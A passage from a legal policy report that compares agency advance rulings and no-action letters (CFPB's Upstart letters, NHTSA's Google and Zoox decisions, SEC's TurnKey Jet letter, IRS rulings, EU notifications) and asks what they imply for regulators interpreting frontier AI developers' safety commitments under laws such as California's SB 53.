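Congress has sometimes given companies much firmer protection against private plaintiffs. Under 29 U.S.C. 259, enacted in 1947, an employer sued by workers for unpaid minimum wages or overtime has a complete defence if it proves that it relied on a written ruling or interpretation from the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division and followed it in good faith. The defence holds even if the agency later withdraws the ruling or a court finds it wrong. An employer can use the defence even if someone else requested the ruling.

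The Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit, similarly protects a lender that follows the regulator's rules and interpretations in good faith (15 U.S.C. 1640(f)). In 1976 Congress extended this protection to interpretations by staff whom the regulator has authorised to give them. A lender can therefore use a staff answer to defeat a borrower's claim, as long as the answer came through the official procedure.

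When an agency makes a mistake, both provisions shift the loss from the company to the people the law was meant to protect. A worker whose employer followed a wrong ruling may never receive the overtime owed under the statute. Congress evidently preferred this to punishing employers for following official advice, but it makes the quality of that advice much more important.

The Securities Act of 1933 is narrower. Section 19(a) protects a person who acts in good faith "in conformity with any rule or regulation of the Commission", even if a court later strikes the rule down. Section 23(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also covers the Commission's orders. In *Van Aalten v. Hurley* (Southern District of New York, 1959), for example, the defendants in a suit over stock transactions pleaded that they had relied on a Commission rule. The plaintiff did not dispute those facts but argued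 that the defendants must have known that two appeals judges had doubted the rule's validity.

A staff no-action letter almost certainly doesn't qualify under either section, because it comes from the staff rather than the Commission. The Second Circuit held in 1994 that such a letter does not become a reviewable order even if the Commission reviews and upholds it.

A requester could argue that the letter interprets a Commission rule, so anyone who follows the letter is conforming to the rule. But the court decides what the rule means, and if it rejects the staff's interpretation, the requester did not conform to the rule. Congress also explicitly protected interpretations in provisions for employers and lenders, which suggests that it did not mean to protect them in the Securities Act. Those provisions are only modest evidence of what Congress meant in 1933, because it wrote them later.

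A plaintiff who has to prove that a company intended to deceive will find this harder if the company described its plan to the SEC and received a favourable no-action letter. Lockhart also thought that a letter might discourage suits over unregistered stock sales. But a requester that wants a legal defence against private suits needs a Commission rule or, under the 1934 Act, an order.

The same would be true of an AI ruling. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, so a private plaintiff would have to sue a developer under some other law. A letter from the Attorney General would not block that suit unless the legislature added a provision like those for employers and lenders.

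| Device | Who is bound | Who may rely on it | Who may still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC no-action letter | Nobody, formally | The requester, but only as the view of a division | The Commission and private plaintiffs can sue the requester; outsiders generally cannot get the letter reviewed |
| CFTC no-action letter | The division that issued it | The beneficiary named in it | The CFTC can sue the beneficiary, though the Fifth Circuit doubts that it is entirely free to; people harmed by a withdrawal have sued the CFTC |
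| IRS private letter ruling | IRS examiners, until the IRS revokes it | The taxpayer that received it | A competitor can sue for its own refund, but is unlikely to win by citing the ruling |
| HHS advisory opinion | HHS and the requester | Only those who joined the request | Other agencies, including the Justice Department |
| Wage and Hour Division ruling | No court, but it provides a defence | Any employer that follows it in good faith | Workers, but the employer has a complete defence |
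| Official lending interpretation | No court, but it provides a defence | Any lender that follows it in good faith | Borrowers, but the lender has a defence |
| Declaratory order | The agency and the named party | The named party, on the facts assumed in the order | People whom the order harms can generally ask a court to review it |

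## What happened when technology companies asked regulators before launch?

Technology companies have sometimes asked a regulator how an old rule applied to a new product. Upstart asked about a credit model, Google about a car with no steering wheel, and TurnKey Jet about a digital token. These cases are probably a better guide for an AI developer than tax or share-resale rulings, because the people who wrote the rules had not imagined the products. Upstart's and Google's products also depended on software that the companies expected to keep changing.

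### Upstart's credit model

Upstart runs an online lending platform for banks. The platform uses a machine-learning model to help decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, based on ordinary credit data and less conventional information about the applicant.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. A model that is not given applicants' race can still reject one racial group more often than another, because a seemingly neutral variable may be closely correlated with race. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The lending platform Upstart told its regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), that it could not be certain how much analysis would be enough to show that its model had no unjustified disparate impact, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Lending Platform’s AI-Driven Underwriting Model*.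 An AI developer might well understand a safety commitment but still not know how much test evidence a regulator would accept.

The CFPB issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart, in September 2017. The agency explained in *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation* that its staff had "no present intent" to recommend action against Upstart under the Act. The letter covered the model as Upstart had described it in its application and in a confidential compliance plan. It lasted three years, as Mondaq's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Alternative Credit Lending Platform* reported, and was specific to Upstart's circumstances.

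In return, Upstart agreed to give the CFPB information about:

- the loan applications it received;
- how it decided which loans to approve;
- how it would reduce the risk to consumers;
- whether the model widened access to credit for people whom lenders had traditionally served badly.

The CFPB wanted this information partly because it was studying how lenders used unconventional data. Upstart later reported that its model gave historically underserved groups higher approval rates and lower interest rates than traditional models did. The comparison was Upstart's own, and it didn't show whether a different model could have done even better.

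Outsiders still questioned Upstart's lending after it received the letter. *Educational Redlining*, a critical report, prompted responses from Congress, and two advocacy groups then took their concerns to Upstart. The groups and Upstart agreed to have the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the fairness of the company's lending. An advance ruling may therefore not end a public dispute.

### The second letter and its early end

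In November 2020 the CFPB replaced the first letter with a much firmer one that ran for 36 months. In 2017 its staff had described what they currently intended to recommend. In the new letter, the agency itself promised not to bring a supervisory or enforcement action for discrimination under the Act unless it first terminated the letter (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Issues New No-Action Letter to Upstart*, 2020). The new letter also covered the CFPB's separate power to act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

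Upstart accepted heavier conditions in exchange. Under a Model Risk Assessment Plan, it had to test its model periodically for adverse effects on particular groups and for how accurately it predicted each group's behaviour, and to look for less discriminatory models. Upstart's *No-Action Letter Application* (2020) presents the new letter and plan as building on the information the CFPB had already collected.

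The CFPB agreed on a testing plan with Upstart and promised not to act while the letter was in force. It does not seem to have told the company how much testing the statute required. This approach was practical because nobody could determine the required amount from the text. The arrangement gave Upstart more certainty than a legal opinion would have, but it gave other lenders much less, because they could not read the confidential parts of the plan and had no letter of their own.

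Upstart also had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to its model, and this condition led to the end of the arrangement. On 13 April 2022 the company notified the CFPB that it intended to add a significant number of new variables, and the CFPB wanted time to evaluate them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term from 36 months to 18, so that it would expire on 30 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues Order Terminating Upstart No-Action Letter* (2022). The CFPB treated the application as a request to end the letter and did so on 8 June, eight weeks after the notice.

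Upstart said it needed to respond to rapid changes in credit markets "by making model changes promptly", as quoted in Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022). Upstart expected to make more urgent revisions soon. In the termination order, which Banking Dive quotes, the CFPB wrote that such changes were "not possible" if the bureau carried out "the appropriate level of monitoring and review".

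Both positions were reasonable. The CFPB had promised not to act over discrimination by a particular model, and new variables could change which applicants the model turned down. If the CFPB had approved the changes without review, its promise would have covered a model it had never examined. But Upstart's banking partners had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, and a lender of that size could lose a lot of money by pricing loans with an outdated model. Upstart chose to give up the letter and update its model.

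In May 2022 the CFPB announced that it would give less emphasis to no-action letters and to its related programme for testing products, which it said had "proved to be ineffective". In the June order it addressed the risk that the public might misconstrue Upstart's letter.

Payactiv, which lets employees draw wages before payday, made the same choice as Upstart. A 2020 approval order from the CFPB gave it a temporary safe harbour under federal lending rules. On 3 June 2022 the CFPB told Payactiv that it was considering ending the order because the company had wrongly suggested in public that the agency endorsed its products. On 21 June Payactiv gave notice that it planned to change its fees. The order covered only its existing products, so Payactiv would have needed the CFPB to modify it. The company asked the CFPB to terminate the order instead, JD Supra reports.

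A frontier developer would probably face the same choice sooner, because it may update a model several times in the period a regulator needs to examine one version. If the regulator ruled that a particular model was safe enough, it would have to review that ruling after every significant update, unless it had approved some kinds of change in advance. But a ruling on whether OpenAI's clause contains a condition about autonomy would stay useful until OpenAI rewrote the clause, even if it released new models in the meantime.

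### Google asks who the driver is

In November 2015 Google was developing a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, because the company feared that passengers would make the car less safe by overriding the computer. But American safety standards repeatedly mention a "driver", which the regulations define as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system".

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and tests cars after certification, but it does not approve them before sale. Google therefore had to decide for itself whether it could truthfully certify a car to standards that assumed a human driver. Chris Urmson, the head of its self-driving project, wrote to NHTSA on 12 November to ask, and in January he added details about the turn signals.

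Google told NHTSA that its self-driving system would control every aspect of driving, and it offered three ways to read the rules. NHTSA could treat the provisions about a driver as inapplicable, treat the self-driving system as the driver, or treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver, even though that person could not control the car. Google proposed whichever reading suited each provision.

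NHTSA's chief counsel replied on 4 February 2016, twelve weeks after Google's request. In *Google -- compiled response to 12 Nov 15 interp request* (2016), he agreed that the self-driving system was the driver. He reasoned that no occupant could meet the definition of a driver, so it was more sensible to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". He applied that reading consistently, including to most of the provisions for which Google had preferred to treat the person in the left front seat as the driver.

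Treating the computer as the driver was a generous interpretation, given that the definition refers to an "occupant". It helped Google less than it appears to, because Google still had to show that the computer met a standard written for a person. NHTSA grouped the requests by what prevented Google from showing this.

NHTSA could settle some points by interpretation alone. It agreed that no standard expressly required a steering wheel. It let Google put the tyre-information label on the left-hand pillar, where carmakers usually put it, even though the rule referred to the "driver's side". A rule on worn brakes let carmakers either warn the driver or provide a way to check the wear by eye, and NHTSA pointed out that Google could use the second option whoever the driver was.

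A larger group of requests failed because NHTSA had no test for compliance. One standard requires certain controls to be "operable by" the driver, and another requires mirrors and a camera image that show the driver what is behind the car. NHTSA accepted that the computer could operate the controls and receive the view as sensor data. But it had no procedure for checking whether the computer's information was as good as what a human gets from a mirror, and it refused to interpret the car as compliant until it had one, which would require a new rule.

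Other requests failed because the wording of a standard plainly ruled them out. Carmakers had to provide brakes that worked "by means of a foot control", turn signals that a person could cancel by hand, and a headlamp switch that responded to the driver's hand or foot. Google's computer could not operate controls by hand or foot. NHTSA explained that it could clarify a term through an interpretation, but would have to amend the rule to change a clear requirement, even if the change would be good policy.

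| Google's question | What NHTSA settled by interpretation | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the driver? | The self-driving system | Nothing for Google's design, though NHTSA would consider updating the definition |
| Where does the tyre label go? | On the left-hand pillar | Nothing |
| Who must be able to reach the controls? | The self-driving system | A test procedure, adopted through a new rule |
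| Who must see behind the car? | The self-driving system, which may use sensor data | Performance criteria and a test, adopted through a new rule |
| Can the car do without a brake pedal? | No, because the standard requires a foot control | An amended rule |
| Can the computer alone work the turn signals and headlamps? | It counts as the operator, but the standard also requires manual controls | An amended rule |
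| Can the computer control the rear door locks? | No answer | More information from Google |

For most of the unresolved points, NHTSA suggested that Google apply for an exemption in the meantime. Google would then have to show with evidence that its design was as safe as a car that met the standard, rather than argue about what the standard meant. NHTSA hinted that it might need convincing by inviting Google, in several footnotes, to reconsider its view that a pedal or steering wheel would never be needed.

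NHTSA limited its answers to the facts in Google's letter and reserved the right to revise those answers if new facts came to light. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant but said "the burden remains on self-driving car manufacturers" to prove that their vehicles met the standards (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future*, 2016).

Google could have prepared some of its request better. It attached two long lists of further provisions without explaining why its reading of each was right. For two of these provisions, NHTSA replied that it did not understand what interpretation Google wanted. For several others, it thought the requirement might be unnecessary in a driverless car but said Google had not shown this. A developer that asked a regulator about every doubtful sentence in its safety framework at once would probably get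 similar replies.

### How the Google letter affected other carmakers

NHTSA had written to one company about one design, but other manufacturers noticed the letter's statement that a carmaker could not validly certify a vehicle unless NHTSA had a way to verify compliance. If that was right, nobody could certify that a car without a steering wheel met the stability-control standard, because NHTSA's test uses a machine that turns the steering wheel.

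Nearly five years later, NHTSA (2020) withdrew this part of the letter. It admitted that it had adopted the position "without substantive discussion" and that the position conflicted with the statute and the agency's own earlier interpretations. Manufacturers had always been free to rely on simulations or engineering analysis. Under the 2020 notice, a company acting in good faith and with reasonable care may certify a car that the agency cannot test in the prescribed way. NHTSA withdrew only the statements about testing and left in place the view that a computer can be the driver.

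In the meantime, according to the notice, some manufacturers had felt unable to certify such vehicles, while others had gone ahead anyway. The letter put the cautious companies at a disadvantage even though it formally did not apply to them. The agency could have avoided this by answering the question about the driver and leaving the general theory of certification for a proceeding in which other carmakers could comment.

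The 2016 and 2020 positions could each be applied to a safety commitment that, like OpenAI's, depends on a capability nobody can yet measure well. A regulator following the 2016 position would refuse to accept that a developer had met the commitment until the regulator had its own test. The 2020 position would let the developer rely on any reasonable evidence, but the developer would be responsible for the result. This second approach is more workable when the technology is new, but the company bears the risk that the regulator will later disagree.

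Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, announced in July 2022 that it had certified its purpose-built robotaxi to all the federal standards. NHTSA investigated the basis for the certification and in December 2024 reported multiple apparent failures to comply, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). Zoox then applied for an exemption.

### Exemptions that allow for updates

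NHTSA (2025) granted Zoox an exemption in a letter dated 4 August 2025 that is much more detailed than the answer to Google. It let Zoox give the public demonstration rides on specified roads in California and Nevada for a year, under 28 conditions. Zoox could not charge fares, and could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had submitted a month of data and met with the agency. It had to report crashes within one business day and send a monthly list of lesser events, such as unplanned disengagements of the driving system. It also had to cover up or remove any label stating that the cars met all federal standards.

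The letter required Zoox to use a named version of its driving software or a later one with at least the same functionality, so Zoox could apparently install routine updates without asking. But it needed permission for any change in how the vehicles operated, which NHTSA defined broadly to include their capabilities, and it had to allow at least 45 days for a reply. The boundary between these conditions is unclear, since a better version of the software may well give the vehicles new capabilities. Even so, Zoox had more freedom to make changes than Upstart, which had to report every significant change before making it.

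NHTSA went further when it let Zoox operate commercially. The second exemption (NHTSA, 2026) runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, lamps and rear visibility that had caused Google trouble ten years earlier. NHTSA accepted that, without the exemption, Zoox could not sell or deploy a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. It will set operating limits in separate authorisations, which it can update and expand as the technology matures while the exemption stays in place.

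Like an SEC exemptive order, the exemption released Zoox from the rules, whereas Google had only asked what the rules meant. An agency can have the power to interpret a rule but not to waive it. In California, for example, an official who could tell a developer what its safety framework required might not be able to excuse the developer from following it.

The rules have changed more slowly. NHTSA asked the public about barriers to driverless cars in 2018, sought comments on testing them in 2019, and adopted a rule on protecting their occupants in 2022, according to its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026). That document, published in March 2026, proposed dropping the requirement for a gear display in cars that no human can drive. NHTSA published a proposal on brake pedals on 26 June 2026, more than ten years after telling Google that only a new rule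 would solve the problem. Driverless cars would no longer need a hand or foot control for the brakes but would still have to stop within the same distance, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. The agency expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has finished updating the standards.

Google got an answer about the meaning of "driver" in twelve weeks. An AI developer that separated questions about what words mean from the other questions in its request could also learn early which of its problems will need a test, an exemption or a change in the law.

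### TurnKey Jet's tokens

TurnKey Jet, a licensed air-taxi operator, wanted to sell digital tokens for buying charter flights. The tokens worked much like a prepaid card recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Customers could use them to pay TurnKey, other carriers or flight brokers, according to Goodwin's *SEC’s TurnKey Jet No-Action Letter* (2019).

The legal question was whether the tokens were securities, which TurnKey would have to register with the SEC unless it found an exemption. Under the Supreme Court's *Howey* test, from the 1940s, an arrangement is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Many companies had sold tokens to fund projects they had not yet built, and buyers often hoped the tokens would rise in price once the projects were built.

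TurnKey's representations removed these features. According to Baker McKenzie's *SEC Issues Its First Cryptocurrency No-Action Letter* (2019), TurnKey would not spend the proceeds on developing its platform, which would be fully working before it sold any tokens. Buyers would therefore not be funding an unfinished project. National Law Review's *SEC Issues TurnKey Jet, Inc. No-Action Letter* reports that every token would cost one dollar, and that customers could use it immediately but transfer it only to other wallets on TurnKey's platform. This left buyers little chance of reselling at a profit. TurnKey also promised not to emphasise any potential rise in the tokens' value when marketing them.

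On 3 April 2019, staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance replied that, on these facts, they would not recommend enforcement if TurnKey sold the tokens without registering them. It was their first no-action letter on a digital token. TurnKey's letter was dated a day earlier, but the process had taken almost a year, according to a CoinDesk report cited in Burr & Forman's *Old Is New* (2019). The final request probably followed a long negotiation, so the dates on published letters can understate how long a regulator takes to answer.

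SEC staff published a general framework for analysing digital assets on the same day as the TurnKey letter. The letter was more concrete, and some readers treated it as a rule, although the staff had promised only not to recommend enforcement. Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Issues First No Action Letter Regarding Tokenization of Digital Asset* called the token "NOT a Security" in its headline and reported one commentator's view that companies now had a template. Regulation Tomorrow's *SEC Issues First No-Action Letter for Unregulated ICO* (2019) doubted that the letter would encourage other companies, because TurnKey had to meet so many requirements.

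Hester Peirce, one of the SEC's commissioners, objected that the conditions went beyond the law. A shop's gift card does not become an investment merely because its owner can give it to somebody outside the shop's system, and it isn't obvious that TurnKey's token would have become one either. The company may have accepted the transfer limit because it was a small concession that made a favourable answer more likely. But once the staff listed the limit in their reply, a lawyer advising the next company could not tell whether it was essential or just helpful, so the safest advice was to copy it.

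A condition can become an informal rule this way without anyone deciding that it should. One company volunteers a restriction, the staff mention it, and competitors treat it as the minimum, although they had no chance to comment on it. The first requester has little reason to object, particularly if its rivals will find the restriction harder to meet. Companies reading the SEC staff's 2025 and 2026 letters on crypto custody and tokenised securities also have to distinguish what the law requires from what one requester volunteered.

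The SEC staff could have reduced the problem by saying which of TurnKey's promises their decision depended on, much as an IRS ruling can include a summary of the controlling facts. This would matter more for frontier AI, because the first developer to obtain a letter would probably be a large company that could afford safeguards its smaller competitors could not. For example, if it offered to have employees monitor all internal use of a model in real time, other developers might feel obliged to do the same, even if they had not promised this in their own frameworks.

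## Why do agencies ration rulings, and why do firms often not ask?

Agencies limit advance rulings largely because lawyers have to write them one at a time. In 1980 the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance was still issuing more than 1,000 letters a year, commonly four pages or longer, according to the SEC. The division began publishing longer general releases, partly so that fewer people would need to ask.

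The IRS also issues fewer rulings than it used to. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, counted 5,782 private letter rulings in 1981, 3,920 in 1989 and 1,436 in 2007, the last year of the study. The agency may be refusing more questions, for instance by adding to its no-rule list, or taxpayers may be asking fewer.

### The SEC stops answering

The SEC itself made the latest cut to its no-action letters. For decades, companies that wanted to leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot, as Cracker Barrel did, first asked the staff for a no-action letter under SEC Rule 14a-8, which lists the permitted grounds. On 17 November 2025, the Division of Corporation Finance said it would stop answering most of these requests until the end of September 2026. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025) quotes the division's reason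 as "current resource and timing considerations following the lengthy government shutdown". The division would still answer requests about proposals that were improper under state law, but it received none.

A company could still get a letter if it stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal. The staff would reply that they did not object, relying solely on that statement. These letters took almost no work, but they did not indicate whether the exclusion was lawful. An AI regulator with too few lawyers could issue similar letters, but no one would learn from them what a disputed safety commitment meant.

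Most companies became more cautious about excluding proposals once the staff stopped checking, although some observers had expected them to exclude proposals freely. Exclusion notices fell by 48.5 per cent, according to Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026), while the number of proposals that reached a vote fell by only about 12.4 per cent, even though investors had submitted considerably fewer. The law firm Freshfields found that 66 per cent of known proposals had made it onto the ballot by mid-June, compared with 59 per cent a year earlier (cited in Hunter, *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals*, 2026).

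The fall in notices overstates the change. In 2025 companies filed 44 notices against one investor, Chris Mueller, who submitted nothing in 2026, and Glass Lewis left out any 2026 notices filed before the announcement. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) found a smaller drop, from 355 requests to 227. It also found that companies excluded 174 proposals, not many fewer than the 192 in 2025. Companies tried to exclude fewer proposals but succeeded more often, which is unsurprising because the staff could no longer refuse their requests.

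Companies were cautious mainly because they might have to defend excluding a shareholder proposal in court. Investors had brought only a handful of these lawsuits in the previous decade, according to *From No‑Action to Court Action* (Solorzano, Rutenberg and Thomas, 2026). In the 2026 season, investors sued at least six companies. AT&T settled within ten days and PepsiCo gave in after one day, and both put the proposals to a vote. Axon, which makes Tasers, agreed to disclose its political spending.

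The other three cases reached a judge. Courts refused to order the insurers Chubb and UnitedHealth to include proposals, but ordered BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer, to include one on deforestation if the investors posted a $20,000 bond. Grannis, Wang and Mainoo (2026) point out in *District Courts Weigh in on Shareholder Proposal Exclusions* that all three judges were making an early prediction about who would win. The judges had few court precedents to work from, because the staff had settled most earlier disputes by letter, and those letters were little help. The judge in the BJ's case treated them "as mere illustrative tools".

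The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that none of the "dire predictions" about the proxy season had come true, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*. That is fair for the number of votes, but the targets of exclusion notices changed. The share aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at John Chevedden, an individual who files many proposals, nearly doubled. Without SEC staff to judge these disputes, an investor's ability to pay for a lawsuit seems to have mattered more.

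On 14 August 2026 the division stopped answering any of these requests, with no end date. It said it needed its staff to review company filings, some of which it must review by law (SEC, *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role*, 2026). A month later the Commission proposed abolishing the rule itself, arguing that it had never had the authority to adopt it (SEC, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). Investors were still lobbying Congress against this in December (McRitchie, *Lobby Day*, 2026).

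The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* suggested a milder change, in which the staff would answer only when a shareholder contested the exclusion or the case raised a significant policy question. Two investor groups have sued the SEC, arguing that it should have asked for public comment before the November change. But no rule had required the staff to reply, so it could stop by posting a short statement on a website. An AI developer that built its release schedule around voluntary letters would risk losing them the same way.

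### Europe's notification system

The European Commission had the opposite problem, because the law gave companies little choice but to ask. Article 85 of the EEC Treaty banned agreements that restricted competition and made them void. An agreement could be exempt if it met certain conditions, such as improving production while giving consumers a fair share of the benefit. Under Regulation 17 of 1962, only the Commission could grant an exemption, and companies generally had to notify it of the agreement to get one. A manufacturer that promised a distributor exclusive rights to a territory might therefore have to notify the Commission or risk a national court refusing to enforce the contract.

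By 1967 the European Commission had accumulated more than 37,000 cases. It dealt with many of them by exempting whole categories of agreement and leaving minor agreements alone. It closed most of the rest with "comfort letters", short informal statements that it saw no reason to act. These letters did not bind national courts, so many companies that had applied for a formal exemption got something closer to an SEC no-action letter.

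The European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) defended the system's early years on the grounds that few people knew much about competition law in 1962 and a central authority could apply it uniformly. But the Commission acknowledged that companies were now also notifying agreements to block lawsuits and investigations in their own countries, since national courts and authorities had no power to grant exemptions. Notifications also did little to expose serious infringements, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2002), presumably because members of secret cartels do not notify their agreements. The Commission closed 379 antitrust cases of all kinds in 2000, down from 582 in 1999, according to figures published by the OECD.

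Regulation 1/2003 ended the system in May 2004. Companies now decide for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions for exemption, and national courts and authorities can apply those conditions too. The Commission can still give informal guidance on a novel question if it does not need to investigate the facts, but it has rarely done so. In July 2025 it issued two guidance letters, one on port operators cooperating to buy low-emission equipment and the other on carmakers negotiating patent licences together.

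Frontier developers are too few to send a regulator 37,000 requests, but they might still file requests for tactical reasons if a pending request delayed enforcement.

### Givati's case against asking

American taxpayers can choose whether to request a tax ruling, and few do. In 2007, the IRS issued 1,436 rulings, while taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the agency. Givati doubts that fees explain this, because the number of rulings stayed fairly steady from 1993 to 2006 while the fee rose. Givati thinks a better explanation is that asking usually weakens a taxpayer's position.

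A ruling request draws the IRS's attention to the transaction. The IRS audited only about 1 per cent of individual and corporate tax returns in 2007, so most taxpayers who did not ask for a ruling would never have to defend a doubtful position. Some large companies can expect an audit every year, but the auditor may miss the doubtful point that a ruling request would disclose.

The request also goes to specialists at the national office, who are less likely than a local auditor to accept a weak argument by mistake. An auditor's mistakes against the taxpayer do little harm, because the taxpayer can appeal them. The specialists may also be stricter because the IRS publishes its rulings, whereas an auditor can accept a generous interpretation without other taxpayers hearing about it.

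Givati's least obvious argument is that a taxpayer can gain by going ahead before the IRS has a chance to object. Suppose a deal would earn $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, with an 80 per cent chance that a court would choose the higher figure, so the expected tax is $68,000. The taxpayer could instead do a deal worth $40,000 after tax.

If the taxpayer asks first and the IRS answers that the tax is $80,000, the taxpayer will switch to the other deal, because going ahead and fighting in court would leave it with only $32,000 on average. The IRS can therefore refuse the lower tax without risking a loss in court. But if the taxpayer has already done the first deal, it can no longer switch. It would then rather sue, and expect $32,000, than pay the higher tax and keep $20,000. If the IRS worries that the case would set a bad precedent, it may give way.

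A taxpayer that asks first does avoid any penalty for getting the law wrong, but Givati thinks this benefit is small, since the IRS can rarely penalise a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. Asking can also pressure the IRS if a refusal would make the taxpayer drop a deal that would have produced more tax.

The evidence for this theory is suggestive. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors are avoiding rulings as disclosure rules expand, which fits the idea that companies dislike drawing attention. But Givati infers taxpayers' motives from their incentives and has no data on taxpayers who considered asking for a ruling and decided not to. The comparison with lawsuits and appeals is loose, because many tax disputes turn on facts that the IRS would not rule on. The worry about precedent has probably weakened since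 2012, when the IRS announced that it would not follow the *IBM* decision on equal treatment.

Taxpayers do ask when a mistake would be very expensive. Givati notes that the IRS issued 123 rulings in 2007 on tax-free spin-offs and transactions by private foundations. If a spin-off fails to qualify as tax-free, the company and its shareholders can both owe tax, and the shareholders may sue the managers. Demand for these rulings was still strong enough in 2026 for the IRS to bring back its narrower ones.

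A frontier developer has less to gain from not asking for a ruling than most taxpayers do. It publishes its safety framework and its safety reports, and watchdogs compare the two, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.3-Codex. Not asking is more tempting when the commitment concerns a model's use inside the company, which outsiders can rarely see. The clause in OpenAI's framework concerned such internal use.

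### When would asking pay?

A rough calculation shows how a developer might weigh a delay against the risk of a penalty. All the inputs are assumptions:

- The developer can release a model today or wait 30 days for a ruling.
- If it does not ask, there is some probability that the state will bring a successful case and collect $1 million, the maximum under SB 53 for one violation.
- The ruling will be favourable and will remove this risk entirely.
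- Preparing the request costs nothing.

The developer should then request a ruling if the delay would cost less than $1 million multiplied by the probability of enforcement. At a probability of 10 per cent, the limit is $100,000, or about $3,300 a day. Even if enforcement were certain, the developer should not wait if the delay would cost more than $1 million. A successful frontier model could easily earn that much in a month, so on these numbers the developer would release the model without a ruling and accept the risk.

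The answer changes if enforcement would cost the developer more than the penalty alone. The table gives the highest cost of delay at which asking for a ruling is still worthwhile. The middle column adds an assumed $20 million loss from reputational damage, such as customers cancelling contracts. The last column replaces that loss with the cost of an assumed injunction, a court order that keeps the model off the market for 180 days. Each of those days costs the same as a day of the original delay.

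| Probability of enforcement | Penalty only | Penalty and $20 million reputational loss | Penalty and 180-day injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $210,000 | About $10,600 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $2.1 million | $250,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $4.2 million | Any amount |

The injunction matters so much because it costs the developer more when the model is more valuable. It lasts six times as long as the wait for a ruling, so once the probability of enforcement reaches one in six, asking is worthwhile no matter how much the developer earns per day. With a fixed penalty, a more valuable model always gives the developer more reason to skip the ruling.

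A wait of thirty days is optimistic. Givati reports that the IRS rarely issued a ruling in under 90 days and could take up to a year on a novel question. With a 90-day wait, the probability of the same injunction would have to reach one in two before asking was worthwhile, even if the ruling were free. The ruling might also be unfavourable, or the request might prompt an investigation that would not otherwise have happened. But a developer that asked while still testing the model might lose no time, and asking could then be worthwhile even at a probability of 1 per cent. A regulator that wants requests should probably worry more about speed and timing than about its fee.

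### Do frequent requesters shape the rules?

If only some companies ask for rulings, they may gain too much influence over how the agency interprets the rule. A large company or law firm that makes frequent requests learns which arguments work. It also chooses which facts to present, and usually no opponent is there to dispute them.

A requester can also withdraw its request when it expects a refusal. Between 2002 and 2006, the IRS received an average of 1,652 ruling requests a year, and taxpayers withdrew 320 of them, or about one in five. Some probably dropped their plans for other reasons, but Givati notes that taxpayers commonly withdraw when a refusal is coming. The IRS publishes only the rulings it issues, so the published record makes its lawyers look more generous than they are. Later requesters cite these rulings, and a lenient interpretation can spread without anyone arguing against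 it.

Defenders of rulings reply that publication and the power to revoke limit this influence. The IMF's *Tax Law Technical Note* (2016) warns about confidential rulings that governments neither publish nor report. When an agency publishes its answers, competitors can ask for the same treatment and critics can point out mistakes. The agency can also revoke a ruling that turns out to be too generous.

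These limits take effect only after the agency has answered. A revocation often applies only to the future, so the first company keeps what it has already gained. Outsiders can rarely challenge the letter in court. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, asks whether mandatory publication would be enough or whether governments should abolish advance tax rulings.

The objection is stronger for frontier AI than for tax, because a few large companies would make nearly all the requests and would know far more about the models than the regulator. Under the SEC's old process for shareholder proposals, the shareholder received a copy of the company's request and could argue against it before the staff replied. Most ruling systems lack this protection.

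## Does any current law let a frontier developer obtain a binding reading?

No frontier AI law in the United States or the European Union lets a developer obtain a binding reading of its own safety commitment on request. Some broader laws come closer. New York lets agencies issue declaratory rulings on the statutes they enforce, and the European Commission can end a case by accepting a developer's promises. In the American states, the usual obstacle is that the official who could give an answer is not the one who can sue.

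### California

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives three state bodies a role but lets none of them issue rulings. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. From 2027, the Department of Technology will review the law's main definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the Legislature change them.

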